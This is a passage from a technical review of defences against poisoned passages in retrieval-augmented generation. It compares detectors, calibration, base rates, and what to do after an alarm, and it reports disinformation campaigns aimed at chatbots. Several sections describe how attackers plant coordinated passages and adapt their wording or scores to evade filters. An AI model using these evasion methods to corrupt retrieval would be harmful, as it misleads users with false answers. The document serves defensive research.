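The system acts when p ≤ α. For a benign question, this happens only if its score ranks in the top α(n + 1), rounded down, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties can only raise p and make a false alarm less likely.

In the Harlan Bridge example, CoordGuard gave the injected group in case C a score of 1.12 and the benign group in case A a score of 0.98. Suppose the operator has 19 calibration scores, of which one is at least 1.12 and four are at least 0.98. Case C then has p = 2/20 = 0.10 and case A has p = 5/20 = 0.25. With α = 0.10, the system deletes the three injected passages in case C and deletes nothing in case A, so the single injected passage there remains.

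With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a system with 19 scores could never act at an α below 0.05. Li and colleagues used 500 benign questions to calibrate CoordGuard. At α = 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, it acted on 5.4%, 9.6%, 20.6% and 30.8% of clean questions, respectively.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this average does little to protect an operator with an unlucky set, because every later p-value depends on that set. With n = 500 and α = 0.10, the long-run false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points across calibration sets, compared with about 4 points with n = 50. The paper's adjusted p-values are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but may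 detect fewer outliers.

The guarantee also requires new benign questions to resemble the calibration set. If an operator calibrates on encyclopedia questions and users then ask about breaking news, the false alarm rate could be much higher than α.

Even when that condition holds, the guarantee does not limit how many attacks the detector misses. At α = 0.10, a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee by acting on 10% of benign questions, but it would also act on only 10% of attacked ones.

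### CoordGuard's trade-off

CoordGuard's score separates attacked from benign questions only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.657 to 0.740 across seven embedding models. Combining several statistics in a logistic regression raised the AUC by at most 0.015. With so much overlap, any threshold that leaves most benign questions unflagged will miss many attacks.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off on Natural Questions with Contriever embeddings. Attack success here counts only questions for which the retriever returned an injected passage.

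| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.328 | 0.576 |
| Act above the 95th percentile of benign scores | 0.330 | 0.444 |
| Act above the 90th percentile | 0.324 | 0.405 |
| Act above the 80th percentile | 0.315 | 0.331 |
| Lowest threshold that keeps clean accuracy at 0.30 or more | 0.302 | 0.267 |
| Always filter | 0.254 | 0.211 |

The first reductions in attack success sacrifice little clean accuracy. Moving from the 95th to the 80th percentile lowers attack success by 11.3 points and clean accuracy by 1.5. Moving from there to always filtering lowers attack success by another 12 points and clean accuracy by another 6.1, which is about four times as much accuracy lost for each point of reduction in attack success.

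The small differences in clean accuracy are uncertain. For the 80th percentile, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.4. Unlike the percentile rules, the rule that keeps accuracy at 0.30 requires the correct answers to the calibration questions.

### When attacks are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are common, but attacks may be rare in normal use. In a test with a different embedding model, the conformal rule at α = 0.10 acted on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. If 1 question in 1,000 is attacked, 100,000 questions include 100 attacked ones and 99,900 clean ones. At these rates, the rule would raise 51 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 1 alarm in 197 would be real.

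By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.51/0.10, or 5.1, whatever the odds were before.

| Share of questions attacked | Real alarms per 100,000 questions | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 5,100 | 9,000 | 1 in 2.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 510 | 9,900 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 9,990 | 1 in 197 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 9,999 | about 1 in 2,000 |

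The true rate of attack is unknown and probably varies a lot between systems. These figures may also be too favourable, because the 51% comes from tests in which the injected passages competed with only 50 benign candidates. When Li and colleagues put the injected passages in the full collection, a threshold that flagged 10% of benign questions caught only 28% of attacked ones. If 1 question in 1,000 were attacked, about 1 alarm in 358 would be real.

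This is an old problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 of the other records, a third of its alarms would be false.

Even a detector with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors for a related threat, planted instructions that take over an AI agent. In the test sets they audited, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alarms would be real if 2% of sessions were attacked, and only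 0.4% if 0.1% of sessions were attacked. At the 2% rate, the share of real alarms ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many benign sessions looked like attacks.

How an operator should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If the system blocks the answer after every alarm, about 10,000 of the 100,000 users get no answer, nearly all of them because of false alarms. That would be hard to justify in a general search tool, though it might be acceptable for questions about drug doses.

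If a person takes two minutes to review each alarm, the team needs about 335 hours to find 51 attacks, and the detector still misses 49. Axelsson believed that operators who saw so few real alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security alerts, concludes that the analysts' budget limits the quality of such a system at scale. Its full pipeline kept 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. A RAG operator with 100,000 questions a day and time to review six false alarms would need an α of about 0.006%, and therefore more than 16,000 calibration scores. CoordGuard would probably catch very few attacks at that level.

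Silent removal is the least harmful response to a false alarm, because the reader often answers correctly without the deleted passages. Compared with the undefended system, removal at α = 0.10 lowered clean accuracy from 0.328 to 0.308 and attack success from 0.576 to 0.325. Over the same 100,000 questions, it would lose about 2,000 correct answers and prevent about 25 false ones, if every attacked question retrieves an injected passage. Removal is therefore worthwhile only if one successful attack does more harm than 80 ordinary wrong answers. Users also cannot tell that anything is missing, so the operator has to measure the loss.

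Kumar and Sahaym describe a threshold that depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to delete a benign passage. If missing an attack is ρ times as bad, the system should delete a passage when its probability of being injected is at least 1/(1 + ρ), which is about 9% for ρ = 10. The probability must be accurate at the real rate of attack, so the output of a classifier trained on data that is one third attacks has to be adjusted first. Kumar and Sahaym also allow a middle range in which the system refers a passage to a person, though their main tests don't use it.

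An operator can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this target for many tests that share one calibration set. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m questions, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/m, and flags the i questions with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that it keeps the false discovery rate below α even though the p-values depend on one another. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) studies bounds on the actual share of false alarms in a batch.

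With 1,000 questions and α = 0.10, the procedure can flag a single attacked question only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration scores. With 500 scores, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so the procedure would flag either no questions or at least 20.

### What to do after an alarm

Deleting the flagged passages removes the false claim but may leave too little context to answer the question, as in case C, or none at all. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on *PoisonedRAG*'s passages for 100 questions, and it returned an empty context for 84. CoordGuard emptied the context for fewer than 0.2% of questions.

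Refilling replaces the deleted passages with others from further down the ranking. In case C, it would restore the two benign passages that the injected ones displaced, both of which give 1931. Li and colleagues tested three ways to choose the replacements, using questions on which the attack had succeeded against the undefended reader. They drew the replacements from ranks that contained no injected passages.

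| After deleting the group | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | Another wrong answer | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refill | 0.210 | 0.122 | 0.608 | 0.060 |
| Refill with the most relevant passages | 0.402 | 0.083 | 0.501 | 0.014 |
| Refill with passages unlike the deleted ones | 0.231 | 0.094 | 0.625 | 0.050 |
| Refill at random | 0.237 | 0.107 | 0.602 | 0.053 |

Avoiding passages similar to the deleted ones did no better than choosing at random, because the correct passages are also about the question's subject.

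When replacement passages were drawn from a source that also contained the deleted ones, choosing them by relevance gave an attack success of 0.759, compared with 0.097 for choosing passages unlike the deleted ones. An operator can exclude passages it has just deleted, but not injected passages it has never flagged.

Down-weighting keeps the suspicious passages but gives them less influence. One version keeps a single passage from each suspicious group, on the idea that passages by one author should count as one vote. In case C, this would leave one passage for each year. In one test, attack success with this method was still 0.488, while an ideal filter that deleted only the injected passages would have reached 0.068. One injected passage is often enough to mislead a reader that has little other evidence. GRADA, which reranks passages instead of flagging them, did better, with an attack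 success of 0.245 at its best setting. Deleting the whole group lowered it further, to 0.153 in the same comparison.

Abstaining after an alarm prevents the reader from giving the attacker's answer, but on a false alarm it also discards any correct answer the reader would have given. If the undefended reader is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged benign questions, abstaining on 10% of all benign questions lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with about 2 points for deletion.

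The system could instead answer from the reader model's memory, but it would need a way to identify when that memory is right. In one test by Li and colleagues, perfect identification raised accuracy on attacked questions from 0.216 to 0.282, while relying on the reader model's own confidence raised it only to 0.219.

An operator can use different thresholds for different actions. The operator can accept many false alarms when refilling, because each does little harm, but refusing to answer needs much stronger evidence.

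### Recalibration and contaminated calibration sets

Li and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change to the retriever, the embedding model, the collection or k, the number of passages retrieved. A new embedding model changes the scale of the similarities, and a new collection changes how similar benign passages are to each other. Changing k matters because CoordGuard's score grows with the size of the group. The size factor is at most 1.79 when k = 5 but can reach 3.04 when k = 20, so a threshold set at k = 5 would be far too low at k = 20. At k = 20, every question produced a group, and filtering every time deleted an average of 15.8 of the 20 passages.

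The questions can change while the system stays the same. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how often the filter acts and how many passages it removes. This can reveal a change in benign questions, but it detects attacks poorly. If 1 question in 1,000 is attacked, the alarm rate at α = 0.10 rises only from 10% to about 10.04%.

Recalibrating a threshold on unlabelled recent traffic is unreliable. Abbasi and colleagues moved their agent detectors to new domains and reset each threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the original alarm rate. One detector's false positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, which was still high. Another detector caught only 12–27% of attacks after the reset.

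Recent traffic may also contain attacks. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) showed in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that such contamination usually makes a conformal rule too cautious about flagging contexts. Suppose 25 of 500 calibration contexts contain an attack and all 25 score higher than the benign ones. At α = 0.10, they make up half of the top 50 scores, so the false alarm rate drops to about 5% and the system misses attacks it would otherwise have caught.

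The opposite error can occur if attacked contexts score low, as those with a single injected passage may under CoordGuard. But even if all 25 scored below every benign context, the false alarm rate would rise only to 10.5%.

Deleting the highest scores from a contaminated calibration set is a poor remedy because many of them are benign. In tests on six sets of images with 5% contamination and a target false alarm rate of 1%, deleting them raised the actual rate to 3.6%. Leaving the contamination in place gave a rate of 0.4%, but a clean calibration set would have caught almost twice as many outliers. Bashari and colleagues recovered most of that loss by having people label the 50 highest scores and removing only the true outliers. Calibrating on just 50 hand-checked examples instead caught nothing, because the smallest possible p-value with that many examples is about 2%, which is above the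 1% target.

Labelling retrieved passages is harder than labelling images. A reviewer cannot tell from the text alone whether the passage that says the bridge opened in 1947 is an attack, an honest mistake or correct, and may have to look up the date.

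## Coordinated and adaptive attackers

Suppose an attacker adds three passages about the Harlan Bridge to a collection of 2.7 million, all written to match one question. The retriever picks the passages closest to the question, so these three can make up most of what the reader sees. If the retriever drew five passages at random, it would pick up one of the three only about once in 180,000 questions. How well a consistency check works depends largely on how many of the attacker's passages the retriever returns.

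### How a negligible share becomes a majority

An injected passage competes only with passages that score well for the same question. With k = 5, it reaches the reader if fewer than five others score higher. In the earlier invented example, the three injected passages each have a similarity of 0.88 to the question and the best benign passage has 0.84, so the injected ones rank first. Five more pages scoring above 0.88 would keep all three out, but even a million more about other subjects would not displace them.

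Li and colleagues measured this effect on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, with four retrieval seeds. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote three passages per question that supported the same false answer in different words. The same model also served as the reader. For each question, a keyword search chose 50 candidates and an embedding model picked the top five.

All three injected passages reached the reader for 52.9% of the targeted questions in the main test but only 19.9% in the full-collection test, because only the full-collection test required them to pass the keyword search. The main test is therefore closer to a worst case. However, the search helped mainly when it kept out every injected passage. When at least one got through, the undefended reader still gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time, compared with 58% in the main test. In another test, a stronger second-stage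 ranking model lowered the rate only from 56% to 47%.

Adding correct documents to the collection helps more, as Zhang and colleagues found with *PoisonedRAG*'s passages. It helped less against another attack in their benchmark, which tries to make each passage as effective as possible by itself. The retriever returned that attack's passages slightly less often than *PoisonedRAG*'s, but the attack still succeeded on 50% of targets after a moderate expansion of the collection and 20% after a large one, compared with 11% and 3% for *PoisonedRAG*.

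### Results by injected count

The table shows attack success in Li and colleagues' tests. Answer voting chooses the most common isolated answer, and the CoordGuard results use its aggressive setting.

| Injected count | No defence | Answer voting | CoordGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.064 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.228 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.543 | 0.519 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.578 | 0.591 | 0.081 |

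The voting figures are grouped by how many injected passages the retriever happened to return for each question, so differences in question difficulty may affect them. The other two columns come from a controlled test that kept the question and the benign passages fixed. The trend within each column is therefore more reliable than a comparison across a row.

Extra injected passages have opposite effects on the two defences because one treats agreement between passages as support for an answer, while the other treats it as a sign of injection. In the voting defence, each further injected passage adds a vote for the false answer and may displace a benign passage. CoordGuard's filter detects tight groups of passages. A lone injected passage usually belongs to no group, but adding a second creates one. With two injected passages, CoordGuard reduces attack success to about the rate at which the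 reader gave the false answer with no injected passages.

Voting can fail when two of five passages are injected, even though they are not a majority. Li and colleagues explain that two passages that support each other can be the largest coherent group when the benign ones are noisy or inconsistent, as in case B. A leave-one-out test can also miss the influence of two such passages, because one remains when the other is removed.

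Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *TriShieldRAG*. Their defence screens documents, re-ranks the retrieved passages by trust and takes a vote among three language models. They had calculated that it would work until half of the retrieved passages were injected. They measured the boundary at 21% on Natural Questions, and at 25% and 56% on two other collections. When five passages are retrieved, 21% is just over one passage. Attack success rose from 13% with one injected passage in five to 42% with two.

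Answers from benign passages can also split the vote. If three benign passages yield "1931", "in the spring of 1931" and "the source gives no date", a vote that compares exact strings gives each answer one vote, and two injected passages that yield "1947" win. *SMSR* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, calls this the consistent minority effect. In one run of 15 scenarios, an attack succeeded 93.3% of the time under an exact-string vote, but only 13.3% of the time when the system counted the same outputs by their conclusions rather than their wording.

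Rating sources by how often they agree with the majority has the same weakness. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested a coordinated bloc of sources that all made generic, uninformative statements. Majority scoring gave the bloc the highest reliability score, while the paper's rule, designed to reward useful information as well as agreement, gave it a very low score.

Results with larger contexts and larger attacks support this explanation. When Li and colleagues retrieved 20 passages instead of five, three injected passages could no longer form a majority, and voting lowered attack success from 0.517 to 0.205. When they still retrieved five passages but wrote five injected passages per question instead of three, attack success against CoordGuard rose from 0.179 to 0.383. The retrieved context may then contain no benign passages to answer from.

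### Several defences under one protocol

Li and colleagues also ran other defences on the same questions with three injected passages. Attack success again covers only questions where the retriever returned at least one injected passage.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.328 | 0.576 |
| Answer voting (RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG) | 0.216 | 0.512 |
| CoordGuard, acting above the 80th percentile | 0.315 | 0.331 |
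| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| TrustRAG with its memory stage | 0.217 | 0.270 |
| BiRD | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 0.192 | 0.167 |

Voting lowered attack success by six points and clean accuracy by eleven. TrustRAG's memory stage lowered attack success by another four points but clean accuracy by eight, perhaps because the reader model could answer few questions from memory (only about 16% in one related test).

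BiRD was close to CoordGuard when both filtered aggressively, but with thresholds that kept clean accuracy near 0.30, BiRD's attack success was 0.479 and CoordGuard's was between 0.27 and 0.30. Even in the aggressive setting, CoordGuard raised accuracy on attacked questions only from 0.158 to 0.200.

In a separate comparison with one retrieval seed, attack success was 0.153 with CoordGuard, 0.245 to 0.352 with GRADA (depending on its settings), and 0.407 with SeCon-RAG. On HotpotQA, also with one seed, attack success was 0.751 with RobustRAG, no better than the 0.735 with no defense, and 0.309 with CoordGuard.

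Li and colleagues tested their own method against attacks they had generated. Their questions had short answers, which made RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG equivalent. When two answers either match or don't, the largest set without a contradiction is the set that gives the most common answer. The two methods produced the same result on every question, so the test is little evidence of how they differ on longer answers. It also doesn't contradict their certificates, which apply only when the useful benign passages have a large enough lead. All the reader models were small. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results, with attack success of 0.528 undefended, 0.477 with voting and 0.145 with CoordGuard.

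The settings used for a competing defence can change how it ranks. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, reran RobustRAG on 30 attacked questions from Natural Questions with different keyword thresholds. Replacing a majority rule with a threshold of α = 0.2 lowered attack success from 16.7% to 6.7% and raised the share of correct answers from 23.3% to 36.7%. They then withdrew any claim that their own defence prevented attacks better than a well-tuned RobustRAG.

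In a 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences developed by other groups against 13 published attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Seven of the attacks are designed to make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker, and the other six to make it refuse to answer. The table gives the range over the seven false-answer attacks on Natural Questions. The last column comes from a refusal attack whose passages the retriever never returned, so it approximates accuracy without an attack.

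| Defence | Correct answers under attack | Attack success | Correct answers, nothing injected retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1–33% | 51–97% | 99% |
| Rewording the question | 0–27% | 60–96% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 0–34% | 50–98% | 96% |
| Embedding-length filter | 0–34% | 50–97% | 96% |
| InstructRAG (reader explains its use of the passages) | 37–57% | 36–62% | 98% |
| Astute RAG | 23–48% | 33–69% | 95% |
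| RobustRAG | 39–46% | 23–31% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 68–72% | 3–6% | 82% |

The two filters that judge each passage on its own made almost no difference. Astute RAG did much better against attacks that try to make the model refuse to answer, cutting the success rate of one from 87% to 1%. RobustRAG refused 14% of questions even when none of the retrieved passages were injected.

Attacks on TrustRAG succeeded far less often here than in Li and colleagues' tests. TrustRAG's accuracy also barely changed from one attack to another, which suggests that it often deleted nearly all the retrieved documents and left GPT-4o-mini to answer from what it learned in training. A 7B reader has less of that knowledge to draw on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even TrustRAG gives only partial protection.

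### When the attacker knows the defence

All of these figures come from attackers who did not adapt to the defence they faced. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who did. Rewording the passages or optimising them for retrieval made them easier to detect. Weakening the coordination among the passages, however, raised attack success against the aggressive filter to 0.290, compared with 0.550 for the undefended system.

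An attacker who chose passages to lower CoordGuard's score raised attack success from 0.180 to 0.219. An attacker who also checked that the passages still misled the reader raised it from 0.166 to 0.225, while success against the undefended system rose from 0.59 to 0.74. Lowering the score helped so little because the aggressive filter deletes the top-scoring group no matter how low its score is.

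A filter with a threshold is more vulnerable to a score-aware attacker. When CoordGuard acted only above the 95th percentile of benign scores, this attacker reduced the share of attacked contexts that CoordGuard acted on from 33% to 13%, and attack success reached 0.505. At the 80th percentile, attack success did not rise. The 95th-percentile threshold, which preserves the most clean accuracy, is therefore also the easiest to evade. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises against the complete defended system.

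*GuardRAG*, which also prunes suspicious clusters, had a filtering score of 99.0% when the attacker only diversified the passages, but 72.0% when the attacker could use feedback from the defence. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, however, no defence-aware attack did better than the ordinary one. That test had only 72 attacked items in a graph-based system, and one of the adaptive attacks failed to produce injected text for 40 of them.

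Varied wording can make injected passages more persuasive as well as harder to filter. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared near-identical injected passages with passages that support the same false answer in different words. They gave a 72-billion-parameter reader six injected passages, two passages that support the correct answer and two others. The reader gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the injected passages were near-copies and 22.8% when their wording varied. With the near-copies, it more often declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's.

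A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-copies and none of the varied groups. A filter based on embedding similarity caught many of the varied groups, but only by also flagging benign pairs of passages on the same topic.

| Similarity threshold | Varied groups caught | Benign same-topic pairs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

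Five passages make ten pairs. If all five are benign and on one topic, and the errors are independent, a threshold of 0.95 would flag at least one pair in about 17% of contexts, and a threshold of 0.90 would do so in about 72%.

Bin Munir and colleagues' defence, TRIS, adds a different kind of evidence. Its first layer re-embeds the retrieved passages with a second model and keeps the largest cluster. The second checks the text for a pattern shared by *PoisonedRAG*'s passages. The third prompts a language model to answer without any passages, then removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update.

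The first two layers left attack success at 32.0% on Natural Questions against an attacker who knew the design and removed the textual pattern. Adding the third layer lowered it to 15.0% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question. These tests used 100 questions, 50 retrieved passages and GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. In a smaller test with 30 questions, TRIS and TrustRAG were indistinguishable. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know the second embedding model or the thresholds.

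### Can opposite signals cover each other's gaps?

Voting works best with few injected passages and CoordGuard with several, so a system could combine them by deleting any group whose score is high enough and then voting among the remaining passages. With the invented similarities used earlier, the injected group scores 1.12 in case C, and the three benign passages that give 1931 score 0.98 in case A. In case B, the two injected passages would score 0.93 × 0.88 × log 3, or 0.90.

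| Rule before the vote | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete nothing | 1931 | Tie | 1947 |
| Delete a group that scores above 1.05 | 1931 | Tie | 1931 |
| Delete a group that scores above 0.85 | 1947 | 1931 | 1931 |

Combining the methods with the higher threshold beats voting alone but leaves case B undecided. A threshold low enough to settle case B deletes the correct passages in case A. A separate threshold for each group size would solve this example, because the benign pair in case B scores only about 0.79. Real scores overlap more than in this example. When at least two injected passages reached the reader, CoordGuard's AUC was 0.80, so one in five comparisons between an attacked and a benign context would still put the two in the wrong order.

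Detection is even harder when the context contains one injected passage and one useful benign passage, because the vote is tied and neither passage can be grouped with another.

Adding layers can also make a defence worse. The ordinary *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 3% of the time against TRIS with its first two layers and 9% with all three. On HotpotQA, the third layer raised attack success from 12% to 31%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the third layer discarding benign passages. The clustering layer also depends on retrieving many passages. Five injected passages are a small minority of 50, so keeping the largest cluster is sensible. When only five passages were retrieved (k = 5), the defence became unstable and attack success was 85–93%.

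The TriShieldRAG results show most clearly why several layers should not be assumed to provide independent protection. On Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG lowered the success rate of an ordinary attack from 79% to 1%. An adaptive attacker then evaded the first layer with all 500 documents tested, and attack success rose to 62%, compared with 56% for the undefended system. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defense and 86% without it.

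The remaining layers could not compensate because they all relied on the same retrieved passages. The three voting models came from different developers, but each read the full context, so the same injected text could mislead all of them. Their agreement reached 0.96 while attack success approached 99%. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that reading passages in isolation, as RobustRAG does, provides more independence than using models from different developers.

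Combining signals therefore improves detection of attacks that ignore the defence, but intermediate cases remain unresolved. These include ties, lone passages on poorly documented subjects, and groups of injected passages varied enough to resemble benign passages on the same topic.

### The Pravda network

Coordinated text on the open web can also break the premise that sources err independently. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Many of its pages can therefore trace back to one source.

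Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) examined the Pravda network for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that the network was deliberately trying to influence chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to Gizmodo. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

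*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes this interpretation. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025, its researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which credible pages are scarce, though they call their study preliminary and could not rule out other explanations.

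The two accounts are partly compatible, because an attacker can look for a data void or help create one. Lawfare argues that repeating the same terms across many fringe sites can exploit a data void. Injected passages face little competition in a void, so three pages can dominate the retrieval results. A consistency check will then find that the pages agree with one another and that nothing contradicts them.

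More recent chatbots also repeat contested or false claims when credible coverage is scarce. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. When they repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time and Mistral 20%. The questions were chosen because credible coverage was missing, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

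GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for one. Blocking the sites did not give the model a credible page to read instead, and the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), although the sample is too small to rule out an effect.

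## Honest passages that disagree and injected passages that agree

A consistency check can fail even when no attacker controls most of the context. Honest sources often disagree, which can lead a detector to delete true passages. They also copy one another, which can look like coordination. And some injected passages do harm without contradicting anything.

### How often honest search results conflict

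Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured natural conflict in much the same way that voting defences look for attacks. They collected up to ten Google results for each of a set of questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous. People then read the results one at a time and noted whether they gave more than one answer. About 25% of the questions had conflicting answers, and 10% had at least three different ones. *ConflictScore* (2026) still cites this result.

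A detector that flagged every context with two different isolated answers would therefore raise a false alarm on about a quarter of ordinary questions. Voting would also be less secure than it sounds, because at least half the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases. The leading answer could still have been well ahead of the next, though, since some results may have given no answer.

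These data can't show how often a minority source is right. The annotators themselves decided which answer was correct, and their most common reason was that most of the results supported it.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. Of the contradictions they collected, 55% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. So a passage that says the Harlan Bridge opened in 1932 is more likely to be an ordinary mistake than an attack, although an attacker could choose 1932 because it looks like a mistake.

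*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts conflicts by cause. Its 458 questions come from datasets known to produce conflicts, so the counts below do not show how common each cause is in ordinary searches.

| Retrieved sources | Questions | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the same answer | 161 | State it directly |
| Give different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them |
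| Express opposing opinions or report opposing findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Include outdated facts | 62 | Use the current one |
| Include misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

Misinformation was the cause for only five of the 182 questions with incompatible answers. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines rank misleading pages lower, which may not happen in a private collection.

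Reader models handled some kinds of conflict badly. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode gave a suitable response 68% of the time, but only 36% for opposing opinions, where models often left out or played down one side. Stating the type of conflict in the prompt raised these figures to 89% and 88%. But the best model identified the type correctly only 65% of the time. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

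### When the newest passage is right

Suppose the question is "Which company operates the Harlan Bridge?" Four passages, written between 2019 and 2024, name Northway. The fifth is a month old and names Calder, which has just taken over the contract. The table shows what several methods would do.

| Method | Effect on the passages | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote among isolated answers | Counts four votes to one | Northway |
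| ReliabilityRAG | Keeps the four older passages, the largest set without a contradiction | Northway |
| Comparison with an outdated closed-book answer | Flags the newest passage | Northway |
| Leave-one-out filter, if the reader first answers Calder | Removes the newest passage, because only its removal changes the answer | Northway |
| CoordGuard's aggressive setting, if the older passages form the only group | Deletes the four older passages | Calder |
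| Trust the newest passage | Ignores the other four | Calder |

Now suppose Northway still operates the bridge and an attacker wrote the fifth passage. The five texts could be the same as before, so every row would stay the same, and the last two methods would now give the false answer.

The witness model used earlier, with the same r = 0.7 and m = 10, gives odds of about 12,700 to 1 for Northway. Those odds are far too high because the model assumes that all five passages describe the same moment. The older ones may all have been right when they were written, in which case they are weak evidence about who operates the bridge now.

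How often such facts change matters more. If 2% of questions like this have an answer so new that only one passage reports it, and attackers plant a similar passage for 0.1% of them, then about 20 out of 21 passages that alone report a new answer are honest, ignoring ordinary mistakes.

Similarity search does not favour the current version of a fact. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moved from port 8000 to port 8080. The statements giving the old and new ports have nearly identical embeddings, so a similarity threshold cannot distinguish an update from a repetition. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

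Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of the questions, but usually left an old version among the top five. One of the two readers Murshed tested did worse with both versions side by side than with the original ranking. Deleting the old version solves that problem if the system can tell that two statements describe the same fact. A rule that matched full names returned the current version first 97% of the time, but only 17% of the time when later statements used shortened names.

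Deletion also creates a risk in a collection that outsiders can write to, because a false "update" could erase the true record. *NuggetIndex* (2026) tested filtering by date. Keeping only passages from within 180 days of the relevant date raised a measure of temporal correctness from 0.840 to 0.921 but reduced recall from 0.497 to 0.002.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a milder remedy, ranking documents by relevance, recency and signs that they had been superseded. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The ranking helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up. An attacker who can choose a passage's date can exploit any rule that favours newer passages.

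### Questions with more than one right answer

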